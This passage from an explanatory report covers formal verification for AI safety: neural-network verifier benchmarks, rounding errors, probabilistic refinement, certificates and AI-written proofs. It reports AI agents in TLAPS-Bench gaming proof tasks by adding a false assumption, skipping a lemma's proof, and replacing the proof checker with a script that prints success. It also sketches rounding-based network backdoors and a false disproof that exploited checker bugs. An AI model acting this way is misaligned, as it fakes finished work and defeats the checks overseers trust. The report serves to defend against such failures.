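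Every tool that Alberti and colleagues tried failed at such comparisons, but verifiers have since improved. The 2026 competition included 50 queries called "isomorphic ACAS Xu". In VNN-LIB, isomorphic networks have the same structure but different weights. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 queries, proving 46 properties and finding counterexamples to the other four. PyRAT solved 40. However, the ACAS Xu networks are small, with only 300 neurons each.

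### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most verifiers model a network using exact real numbers, but the running network usually stores each number in 32 bits. At that precision, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The result depends on the order of operations, which an ONNX file does not fix.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe two attacks that exploit this gap. Jia and Rinard's algorithm takes a network proved safe over real numbers and searches for an input on which the floating-point version fails. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that are undetectable to anyone who ignores rounding. An attacker could use a sum like the one above as a switch, since it always gives 1 in exact arithmetic but can give 0 on a real machine.

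The same effect can occur by accident. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, in an order that may vary, and some software chooses different algorithms for the same layer depending on the workload. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which the same training run gave accuracies that differed by 2.9 per cent across platforms. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. They scored the tools both exactly and with a tolerance of one in a million. The tolerance raised the number of wrong answers from 55 to 437 for one tool and from none to 19 for another.

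For 2026, the organisers fixed the software version and machine type used to check counterexamples. A counterexample that works only with a small tolerance still earns its tool full points, but it no longer counts as evidence against a tool that reports a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that these changes make the scoring reproducible but do not settle the right answer in borderline cases.

Engineers can account for rounding in several ways. They can prove a slightly stricter bound than they need. For example, if rounding can change the output by at most 0.001, proving y ≤ 0.799 guarantees y ≤ 0.8. PyRAT's developers say that its calculations remain sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also convert the network to integers, usually 8-bit, so that the order of addition doesn't affect the result. But verifiers designed for real numbers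 don't handle these networks directly, and coarse rounding can make the network violate the property. On the competition's benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with almost entirely binary weights, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases, and no tool proved robustness in any case.

The remaining option is to verify the code that runs. Cordeiro and colleagues report that existing software verifiers struggle with the size of neural network code, while automated testing works better but does not provide a proof. The Safe ONNX group's proved operators could avoid part of this problem. The group's tool extracts C code that fixes the order of the operations, and a proved compiler could preserve that order in the machine code. Export would then be much like one of CompCert's compilation steps, although a proof over real numbers would still need a limit on the rounding error.

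### The distance to frontier models

In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases and gave one wrong answer. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The results vary less with size than one might expect:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases α,β-CROWN solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
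| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Some of the VGG-16 cases allow only one pixel to change, which makes them much easier to verify than cases where all 150,528 values in the image can change. For the vision transformers and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, the benchmark excludes images that a simple method could already verify, so the figures understate how many ordinary images the tools could verify.

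The transformers matter most for AI safety, because large language models have the same basic design. The benchmark's transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60 per cent of images correctly. The benchmark's creators kept them small because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The benchmark's creators had also removed most images with known counterexamples, so this benchmark would rarely expose a tool that reports proofs too readily.

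*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further, to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. It proves bounds on how attention in the model's first two layers behaves when the input changes slightly. The bounds do not cover the text the model produces, and frontier models are more than a thousand times larger.

Verification is also hard because a requirement on a language model usually covers all texts of some kind, and the number of texts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* notes that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try a number of sequences proportional to that total. It concludes that verification is practical only for sets of texts whose structure a short formula can describe.

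For now, developers can verify a small filter that screens the messages a language model receives. The competition's safeNLP benchmark contains two such classifiers, each with about 4,000 parameters. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other concerns medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier then checks whether the classifier correctly labels every point in a box that contains the numbers for many rewordings of one sentence. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662, although some of the counterexamples may be points that no real sentence produces. If a developer updates the language model that produces the numbers, the rewordings may fall outside their boxes, and the 418 proofs would no longer cover them even though the classifier has not changed.

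## Refinement for probabilistic and uncertain models

Many safety requirements limit the probability of an accident, and refinement by trace inclusion does not preserve such limits. Engineers therefore need kinds of refinement that account for probabilities and for events of unknown probability.

### ARIA's requirements for a specification language

In its April 2024 call for proposals, ARIA says that a language for guaranteed safe AI should be able to express many, if not all, of the kinds of model that scientists already use, such as differential equations, Markov chains, Bayesian networks, games with several players, and probabilistic programs. ARIA counts large language models as probabilistic programs. Users should be able to combine different kinds of model, for example by feeding the output of one into another. The language should also handle a neural network with 100 million parameters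 without treating it as a black box.

Models should be able to combine chance, such as the roll of a die, with unknown choice, which computer scientists call *nondeterminism*. An unknown choice has several possible outcomes but no stated probabilities. ARIA also wants engineers to be able to prove three relations between models:

- **exact simulation**, in which one model matches the other's behaviour step for step;
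- **sound abstraction**, in which a simpler model allows everything that the detailed one can do, and perhaps more;
- **approximation**, in which the behaviour of the two models differs by at most a stated distance.

Ammann's May 2026 thesis keeps the mixture of model types, the two kinds of uncertainty and the demand for certificates. It adds that state spaces need not be finite, and that a specification might limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. It refers readers to the 2024 call for details of the three relations instead of restating them.

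ARIA's programme page lists 22 theory projects, seven of which have closed. The active ones include work on distances between systems (Filippo Bonchi, Pisa) and certificates for probabilistic requirements (Mirco Giacobbe, Birmingham). Together the teams are supposed to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages, which the page still describes as an intended output. Two of the project leaders, Capucci and Myers, have already published a theory of how to combine certificates for the parts of a system (*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, 2026).

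### Refining programs that make random choices

A single bad trace usually proves that an ordinary program has a bug, but a program that makes random choices can produce odd traces even when it is correct, so a failed test may not reveal anything. In *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs*, McIver and Morgan (2020) therefore prefer to build the proof along with the program. They extend the refinement calculus, in which wp(S, Q) is the condition on the starting state that ensures program S finishes with Q true.

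In their version, Q is an *expectation*, a function that gives each final state a number, and wp(S, Q) is the average value that Q will have when S finishes. If Q is 1 in safe states and 0 in all others, wp(S, Q) is the probability of finishing safely. The two kinds of uncertainty have different rules:

- if a program runs S with probability p and T otherwise, its value is p · wp(S, Q) + (1 − p) · wp(T, Q);
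- if the choice between S and T is unknown, its value is the smaller of wp(S, Q) and wp(T, Q).

The second rule takes the minimum because a guarantee has to hold whichever choice is made. This minimum can depend on the order of events. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin, another person chooses which face of a second coin to show, and the two faces are required to match. The guaranteed probability of a match is ½ if the person chooses before the toss, but 0 if they choose after seeing it, because they can pick the opposite face. An engineer who models an attacker as this kind of choice must decide what the attacker knows at each point.

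T refines S if

wp(S, Q) ≤ wp(T, Q) for every Q.

This is the ordinary definition of refinement if Q takes only the values 0 and 1 and the programs make no random choices, and the three laws of refinement still hold. Every lower bound on the probability of a good result in the model also holds in its refinement. The driverless car that always brakes too late passed the trace inclusion check but fails this one, because its model brakes in time with probability 0.999999 and the car does so with probability 0.

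A specification can also leave a probability partly open. McIver and Morgan give the example of a coin that shows each face with probability at least ⅓. A fair coin refines it, and so does one that shows heads two-thirds of the time, but one that shows heads nine times in ten does not. If a model leaves nothing open and always finishes, only programs with exactly the same probabilities refine it, because making one result more likely makes another less likely. So if the hospital's design adds a random whole number from −10 to 10 to its published patient counts, with probability 1/21 for each number, a program that always adds 0 does not refine it.

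*Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) put this logic into the theorem prover Isabelle, so a machine can check such proofs.

### A robot in two corridors

McIver and Morgan's logic describes the state in which a program finishes. For systems that keep running, engineers often use a *Markov decision process*, in which every state has one or more options and each option is a probability distribution over the next state. The model does not specify which option the system takes, so a requirement must hold for every way of choosing.

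Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine down two corridors. In each corridor it can go fast, with a 2 per cent chance of falling over, or slowly, with a 1 per cent chance. In the worst case it goes fast in both, and the probability of a fall is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96 per cent. If the developer makes the robot go slowly in the second corridor, the worst case becomes 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 2.98 per cent. If the robot must go slowly in both, it becomes 1.99 per cent. Each version refines the one before by removing options, so the worst case cannot get worse, and a limit of 4 per cent proved for the first model holds for all three.

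Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, give a definition of simulation that covers this case. A relation R may link a state q of the new system to a state q′ of the old one if the same basic facts are true in both and, for every option μ in q, there is an option μ′ in q′ such that

μ(A) ≤ μ′(A)

for every set of states A that is closed under R, meaning that if A contains a state, it also contains every state that R links it to. If the developer added a sprint with a 5 per cent chance of falling, the check would fail, because no option in the old model makes a fall that likely.

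The simulation check can also reject harmless changes. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between fast and slow falls with probability 1.5 per cent and gets through the corridor with probability 98.5 per cent. Neither of the old options has these probabilities, so neither matches. McIver and Morgan's logic accepts the coin toss because the average of the two options' success probabilities is never below the lower one. The simulation check would accept it too if the model contained every mixture of its options.

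Engineers write requirements on Markov decision processes in *PCTL*, a temporal logic with probabilities. An example is "the probability of ever falling is at most 4 per cent". *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement for POMDPs* (2017) notes that simulation preserves the safety fragment of this logic, which contains such upper bounds. Simulation can fail to preserve lower bounds, such as "the medicine arrives with probability at least 95 per cent". In Chadha and Viswanathan's definition, the probabilities of an option may add up to less than 1. This allows for a system that stops, so a robot that never leaves the pharmacy passes the check.

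| Relation | What it preserves | Does a system that does nothing pass? |
|---|---|---|
| McIver and Morgan's refinement | Lower bounds on the probability of finishing in a good state | No, since a program that never finishes scores 0 |
| Simulation | Upper bounds on the probability of reaching a bad state | Yes |
| Bisimulation, in which each system matches the other with equal probabilities | Every PCTL formula | Only if the original also does nothing |

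Bisimulation preserves the most but permits the fewest changes. It would not even let the developer remove the robot's fast option.

### Sound abstraction

Refinement starts from a simple model and adds detail. Someone who models the physical world often has to work in the other direction, from a detailed description that is too large to verify to a simpler one. Dalrymple and colleagues define when this is safe. Let f: X → Δ(X) describe how the detailed system moves from each state to a probability distribution over next states. Let A be a set of abstract states, a: X → P(A) a relation that gives the abstract descriptions of each detailed state, and g: A → Δ(A) the abstract system's movement. The abstraction is sound if

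f ⨟ a ⪯ a ⨟ g.

Here ⨟ means "first the left, then the right", and ⪯ means that the right-hand side allows everything the left-hand side does. If the real system takes a step and the engineer then describes the result in abstract terms, the abstract model must have allowed that result from the start.

Take an electric motor that can be cool, warm or burnt out. These are its probabilities for the next hour:

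| Now | Cool | Warm | Burnt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Warm | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Burnt out | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The abstract model merges cool and warm into a single state, "working". No single probability of burning out would be right for both, so g returns a set of distributions, as the world models in the same paper do. From "working", g allows any probability of burning out up to 0.01. Taking a real step and then applying the abstract description to the result gives a probability of 0.001 for a cool motor and 0.01 for a warm one. The abstract model allows both, so it is sound. A limit of 0.005 would be above the motor's long-run average, but the abstraction would be unsound because a warm motor would exceed that limit.

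In the abstract model, the probability of burning out within ten hours is at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. The true figure for a motor that starts cool is about 2.2 per cent. The bound is correct but more than four times the true figure, because the abstract model omits the fact that the motor is usually cool. Keeping more states would tighten the bound, but the model to be verified would be larger. A coarse model can also remain valid when the system changes. If the factory fits a different motor, the engineer only has to check that it also burns out with probability at most 0.01 in any hour, and everything proved about the abstract model still applies.

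Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. Level 4 consists of models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. They call this approach very ambitious, mainly because building and verifying such models would take immense computation.

### Ignorance as a set of distributions

"Any probability of burning out up to 0.01" is an example of a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. ARIA's call describes credal sets as an elegant starting point for combining chance with unknown choice.

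Suppose nobody knows how often drivers will give way to a new kind of delivery robot. If a model sets the probability at 50 per cent, a proof may come to rely on the assumption that about half of them will. Allowing any probability from 20 to 90 per cent assumes much less, and a guarantee then has to hold over the whole range. ARIA's call defines correctness in this way, requiring the probability of harm under every model in the class to stay within the limit society has set.

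The modeller also has to decide whether an unknown probability can change over time. Suppose someone tosses a coin twice, and it lands heads with probability p between ⅓ and ⅔. If p is fixed, the chance of getting the same face twice is p² + (1 − p)², which is at least ½. If p can change after the first toss, the guarantee drops to ⅓, because the second toss might favour the opposite face. Dalrymple and colleagues' world models allow such changes because they return a new set for each state and action. Their guarantees therefore hold in both cases but can be too pessimistic when the probability is fixed.

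World models also go through development steps. A model might assume that between 20 and 90 per cent of drivers give way. If new data narrow that range to 40–70 per cent, the new model refines the old one and every proved bound still holds. If the data show that only 10 per cent give way, the true value lies outside the original range, and the old proofs do not apply to the real road.

### Errors that add up

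Most retrained or compressed networks do not refine their predecessors exactly, even in the probabilistic sense. Engineers can instead measure how much two versions differ. One measure, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most δ, an event with probability p before the change has probability at most p + δ afterwards.

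A developer can sometimes bound δ by comparing the two versions on the same journeys, with the same weather and traffic. If the compressed steering network gives the same commands as the original on all but one journey in 10,000, the probability of any event, including a crash, differs between the two versions by at most 10⁻⁴. The developer would usually estimate that proportion from a sample, which gives statistical evidence rather than a proof.

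Like the bounds on the difference between two networks' outputs, these distances add up over successive steps. Suppose the developer has proved that the probability of a crash is at most 10⁻⁶, and then compresses, fine-tunes and exports the network, each time changing any event's probability by at most 10⁻⁴. The guarantee that remains is

10⁻⁶ + 3 × 10⁻⁴ = 3.01 × 10⁻⁴.

This bound is about 300 times weaker than the original, and nearly all of it comes from the three steps. Keeping it below 2 × 10⁻⁶ would require each step to change probabilities by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

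Errors in the world model similarly add up over time. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' (1 − ε)ⁿ rule, ε = 10⁻⁴ and n = 1,000 give a guarantee of about 0.905, which leaves a failure probability of up to 9.5 per cent. Proving a crash bound of 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶ would barely change that figure. Reducing the world model's contribution to 10⁻⁶ over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about 10⁻⁹.

Total variation is too strict for many physical systems. If one version of a robot always stops at 2 metres and another at 2.001, their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because they never stop at the same place. ARIA's call suggests a *Hausdorff–Kantorovich distance* instead. The Kantorovich part measures how far, on average, one version's outcomes would have to move to match the other's, which is 1 millimetre here. The Hausdorff part extends this to sets of distributions. But even when the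 Kantorovich distance is small, an event's probability can differ greatly between the two versions. If there is a step down at 2.0005 metres, the first robot never falls and the second always does. A small distance therefore preserves only requirements that the first version satisfied with some margin.

### Certificates for stability and safety

A certificate lets developers re-prove a bound after each change without starting over. The oldest kind is the *Lyapunov function*, which proves that a system settles down. It assigns each state x a number V(x) that is 0 at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls whenever the system is not at rest. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves much like this. An engineer who has such a function can prove that the system settles by checking how V changes in each state, without solving the equations of motion.

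A *barrier function* B proves that a system never reaches an unsafe state. B is at most 0 in every starting state and above 0 in every unsafe state, and no step can take the system from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. The condition B ≤ 0 is therefore an invariant.

With random disturbances, V will sometimes rise by bad luck, so the conditions can only apply on average. A *supermartingale* is a non-negative quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. Suppose a robot is three steps from its charging station and seven steps from a staircase on the other side. Each move takes it one step closer to the station with probability ⅔ and one step closer to the staircase with probability ⅓. Let k be its distance from the station, and V = 2ᵏ⁻³. The expected next value is

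⅔ · ½V + ⅓ · 2V = V,

so V is a supermartingale. It starts at 1 and would have to reach 2⁷ = 128 at the staircase. A gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 128 chance of ever reaching £128, and the same argument limits the robot's chance of reaching the staircase to 0.78 per cent. The exact probability is 0.68 per cent.

This certificate shows that the robot avoids the staircase but not that it ever reaches the station. A *reach-avoid supermartingale* covers both. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, state the conditions as follows, for some λ > 1 and ε > 0:

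- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state;
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state;
- V(x) ≥ λ in every unsafe state;
- in every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ λ, the expected next value of V is at most V(x) − ε.

The system then reaches the target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. For the robot, V = 1.5ᵏ⁻³ works, because its expected next value is about 0.94V. At the staircase V is 17.1, so the guaranteed probability is about 94 per cent. The true probability is over 99 per cent, so in this example proving progress as well as safety makes the bound looser.

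Žikelić and colleagues also improved the general bound. If V can rise only by a limited amount in one step, the system needs at least N steps to reach an unsafe state. If the expected value of V also shrinks by a factor γ at each step, the guarantee becomes 1 − γᴺ/λ. With the values from their experiment and λ = 100, the guarantee rises from 99 to 99.87 per cent.

### Learning a certificate and checking it

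Such a function is hard to write by hand for a neural controller, so researchers train a second network to compute V. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) introduced the method that Žikelić and colleagues build on. The training program samples states, measures how much V violates each condition, and adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the violations.

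A checker then lays a grid over the state space and tests the conditions at each grid point with a safety margin. The Lipschitz constants of the controller, the dynamics and V limit how much each can change between neighbouring points, so if the margin is large enough, the conditions also hold everywhere in between. Points that fail go back into the training data, and the process repeats. The guarantee depends on the checker, the model of the dynamics and the assumed distribution of the disturbances, but not on the training.

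The grid limits how many dimensions the system can have. With 100 points along each dimension, two dimensions need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Discrete systems allow other checking methods, and Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) trained certificates for hardware designs in *Neural Model Checking*.

Certificates suit systems that change often. Only the last of the four conditions on a reach-avoid supermartingale involves the controller, so after fine-tuning, the developer can keep V and recheck that one condition. If it still holds with the same λ, the new version keeps the original guarantee of 1 − 1/λ. If it fails, the developer can continue training V from its existing weights.

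### Nine rooms

Žikelić and colleagues tested whether certificates for short tasks can be combined into one for a long task. Their simulated robot must cross a square of nine rooms from one corner to the opposite one without touching certain walls, with random noise in every step. When they trained a single controller for the whole route, the robot occasionally hit a wall, and the method found no certificate.

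The CLAPS algorithm divides the journey into shorter ones between the centres of rooms. It trains a controller and a certificate for each, with a limit of four hours per task, and searches for the highest probability it can prove. Each short journey ends in the region where the next begins, so the algorithm can multiply their probabilities. It found certificates for nine short journeys, with guarantees between 57.7 and 75.1 per cent. The best complete route used three of them and had a guarantee of 33.0 per cent. The algorithm failed on the simplest route, through the bottom-right room, which a person might well have picked by hand.

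The combined controller's guaranteed success rate of one in three is too low for a hospital robot. But the figure is only a lower bound, and none of the journeys that Žikelić and colleagues plotted for the controller touched a forbidden wall. The result shows that combining certificates can work where training one for the whole task fails. It also shows that the guarantee can shrink quickly as stages are added. Ten stages at 99 per cent each would give an overall guarantee of about 90 per cent, while ten at 73 per cent would give about 4 per cent. Žikelić and colleagues add that the algorithm may fail to find any controller and that it handles only temporal-logic requirements built from tasks of reaching one region while avoiding another.

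### Combining Lyapunov functions

The nine-room method combines tasks that run in sequence. Capucci and Myers use contracts to study components that run at the same time and affect each other. To combine components, the engineer proves that their guarantees and the assumption about the outside world together imply each component's assumption.

For Lyapunov functions, true and false become numbers. A component with state x and input a has a function φ that satisfies

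rate of change of φ ≤ α(a) − κ(φ),

where α measures how hard the input pushes the component away from rest and κ how strongly it returns. A boiler and a room illustrate how two such functions combine. Let x be the boiler's deviation from its normal temperature, a an outside disturbance and y the room's deviation, and suppose that

- x changes at the rate −x + a;
- y changes at the rate −y + x/2.

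For the boiler, the rate of change of x² is −2x² + 2ax, which is at most a² − x². For the room, the rate of change of y² is −2y² + xy, which is at most x²/4 − y². Adding the two gives

rate of change of (x² + y²) ≤ a² − ¾x² − y² ≤ a² − ¾(x² + y²).

The sum is therefore a Lyapunov function for the pair. The boiler's influence on the room uses up a quarter of the boiler's tendency to return to normal. Capucci and Myers call this tendency the *slack*, and the components must have enough of it. If the room reacted to 2x instead of x/2, the boiler's influence would contribute 4x², the boiler could offset only x² of that, and the proof using the simple sum would fail. The engineer could repair it by counting x² five times in the sum.

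Capucci and Myers also prove a substitution rule, which is refinement applied to certificates. Suppose a function σ maps each state x of a detailed system to a state σ(x) of a simpler one, and σ(x) follows the simpler system's dynamics as x changes. If φ certifies the simpler system, then φ(σ(x)) certifies the detailed one. The limit on the number of cars carried over to the more detailed model of Abrial's bridge in the same way. For Lyapunov functions, the detailed system's resting point must be the only state that σ maps to the simpler system's resting point. Otherwise σ could leave out a variable that drifts away while the certificate stays at 0.

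The paper includes no implementation or experiments. Its Lyapunov results cover systems of differential equations without random disturbances, so they prove stability rather than a bound on the probability of harm. Capucci and Myers plan to extend the framework to supermartingales, which would cover random systems and a much wider range of temporal requirements.

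## Checking the specification and the proof tools

Capucci and Myers proved their substitution rule on paper. A mistake in that proof could invalidate every certificate derived with the rule, however carefully engineers applied it. In general, three things can be wrong even when a proof exists: the tool may accept an invalid proof, the method may permit an invalid step, or the specification may omit something that matters. In the car park example, a faulty tool might accept a false sum in byte arithmetic, a faulty method might let the engineer skip the proof for departures, and a faulty specification might set the wrong limit.

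### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof, written with AI assistance, that the theorem prover Lean accepted. According to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited an error involving certain recursive data types in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step. The developers fixed the error within an hour of receiving a report that isolated it.

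Lean users often run a second checker as a precaution. One of these, nanoda, did not have the same bug, but according to the release notes from Lean (2026), Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, so two independently written checkers accepted the same false theorem. A week earlier, Lean (2026) had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other theorem provers.

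A second checker protects well against honest mistakes, because an accidental error is unlikely to trigger a different bug in each program. It protects less well against an author who searches for bugs and combines them, and AI systems can now do that search. A stronger remedy is to prove the checker itself correct. Two newer checkers for Lean, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

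An AI agent can also leave the kernel alone and tamper with its surroundings. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TLAPS-Bench*, observed three such attempts by agents that had to prove properties of distributed systems:

- one agent added a false assumption, from which anything follows;
- one relied on a helper lemma whose proof it had left out;
- one replaced the proof checker with a script that printed a message of success.

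The team's software now makes the specification read-only, traces every lemma a proof depends on, and repeats the final check in a fresh environment with the original tools.

Even a valid proof leaves the program dependent on unproved software. A post on kirancodes.me describes random tests of lean-zip, a program that handles ZIP files and has proofs in Lean. A malicious 156-byte file made Lean's runtime write past the end of a 23-byte buffer. The tests also crashed lean-zip's archive reader, which used a size written in the file without checking it. Nobody had specified the archive reader, so no proof covered it.

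### Proving that a rule is sound

A proof rule can be invalid even if the tool applies it correctly. Suppose component A guarantees x = 1 as long as y = 1, and component B guarantees y = 1 as long as x = 1. A careless rule for combining contracts would allow each guarantee to satisfy the other's assumption, so we could conclude that x and y are both 1. But two components that always output 0 satisfy both contracts, since neither assumption ever holds. The rule becomes valid if each guarantee depends only on the other component's output at an earlier step and both outputs start at 1.

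To exclude mistakes of this kind, researchers prove a *soundness theorem*: if the rules derive that S satisfies φ, then S ⊨ φ. They define S ⊨ φ inside a theorem prover, independently of the rules, and show for each rule that its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. By induction, every conclusion derivable from the rules is then true. Affeldt and colleagues did this in Rocq for their differentiable logics. Researchers need to prove soundness only once per method, however many systems engineers verify with it.

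The theorem is about the rule, but a program that implements the rule can still contain errors. While preparing their benchmark, Cheng and colleagues found that TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+, expanded one kind of nested definition incorrectly. They had to rewrite a MongoDB specification to avoid the bug.

### Network verifiers that show their work

Network verifiers are much larger than proof kernels, and their developers optimise them for speed. Even the winner of the 2026 competition gave one wrong answer. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature verifier correct as nearly infeasible. Instead, the verifier can output a proof with each answer, and a much simpler program can check that proof.

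For example, to prove y ≤ 0.8 for the two-neuron network from the discussion of branching, the verifier split the problem into the cases x ≥ 0 and x < 0. The proof consists of these cases and the number by which to multiply each inequality. In the first case, y = 0.6x, so multiplying x ≤ 1 by 0.6 gives y ≤ 0.6. Finding these numbers may take a long search, but the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every x and that the arithmetic contradicts y > 0.8.

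The list can be enormous for a real network. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that such proofs use a lot of memory and slow down the checkers. Its algorithms remove steps that the final result does not need. This adds 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time, on top of the time needed to produce the proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) saves effort by first looking for a smaller network that allows everything the original can do. It produces a proof only once a verifier has established the property for the smaller network. The complete proof has two parts, which show that the smaller network has the property and that it covers the original. This method adds a certificate to the sound abstraction described in the previous section.

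The proof checker must also be reliable. Marabou includes one, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that it is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could make it accept a false inequality. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports that researchers have since built the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. Tools such as Vehicle and CAISAR would still have to incorporate such checkers, and verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees do not yet have them.

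### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Human experts spent years on the seL4 proofs, and formal proofs in mathematics have taken similar effort. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

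Proofs about distributed systems are more comparable to the seL4 work, and TLAPS-Bench measures how well AI can write them from start to finish. One example in the benchmark is Raft, a method by which a group of servers elects a leader. No two servers may lead in the same term. This requirement is too weak to prove by induction on its own, so the agent has to find a stronger invariant, which is that every leader has votes from a majority and no server votes for two candidates in one term. Any two majorities share a server, and that server votes for only one candidate per term, so a term cannot have two leaders.

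The November 2026 results cover 70 properties of 12 systems. Each model had three attempts and counted as successful if any of them worked. The cost includes all the failed attempts:

| Model, at maximum effort | Properties proved | Total cost | Cost per property proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 | $329 | $11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | $1,086 | $36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 | $5,602 | $373 |
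| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | $31 | $4 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each proved all 15 properties of FLASH, a protocol that keeps copies of data in different processors consistent. Most failures were unfinished proofs in which the agent had not found a strong enough invariant. More effort does not always help. Terra, for example, wrote about 13,000 lines trying to prove two properties of the leaders in ZooKeeper, a system for coordinating servers, but proved neither. Astra proved both by treating recorded votes and messages in transit as the same kind of support for a leader.

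Only one of the 70 targets was a refinement proof. The task was to prove that a cache protocol called Wildfire does only what the Alpha processor's memory model allows, and no AI model completed it. One case is too few to show that refinement is especially hard for AI, but it does show that models that find other proofs for a few dollars can still fail at the kind of step safe-by-design development depends on.

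AI can also write the specifications. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool whose agents read a system's code, write a TLA+ model of it and state what should always hold. A model checker then searches the model's states for violations. Such specifications had previously taken the same researchers months, but Specula's runs took 1.4 to 9.9 hours. Across 48 systems, the tool found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. By the time of the paper, developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs the team had reported. One was a deadlock that had been in GCC's library for parallel programs since 2021. In a similar experiment, described in *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), agents wrote specifications and more than 1,200 checked theorems for three codebases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

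Model checking covers only the states it explores, so Specula finds bugs but doesn't prove that none remain. Cheap bug-finding also saves money on proof, because an engineer can discard a false property before anyone tries to prove it.

### Twenty lines to read and seventeen million to check

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It has 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the proof checker nanoda checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers had also run con-leche, con-ron, Lean's own kernel and several other checkers within a day. They used an exported copy of the proof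 so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

People still had to check that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. They could do this because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had examined it, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. The release also contained related theorems whose statements were new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through all the statements, twenty-odd lines in total, and shows what each condition excludes. In two of them, replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" would make the theorem false.

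Some statements are much longer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry in algebra. The definitions behind its statement take about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Of 290 mathematical papers that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

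Mathematicians can catch some such mistakes because they make a theorem impossible to prove. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows a, b and c to be 0, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake in a software specification often has the opposite effect, because it usually leaves something out, and a weaker specification is easier to prove.

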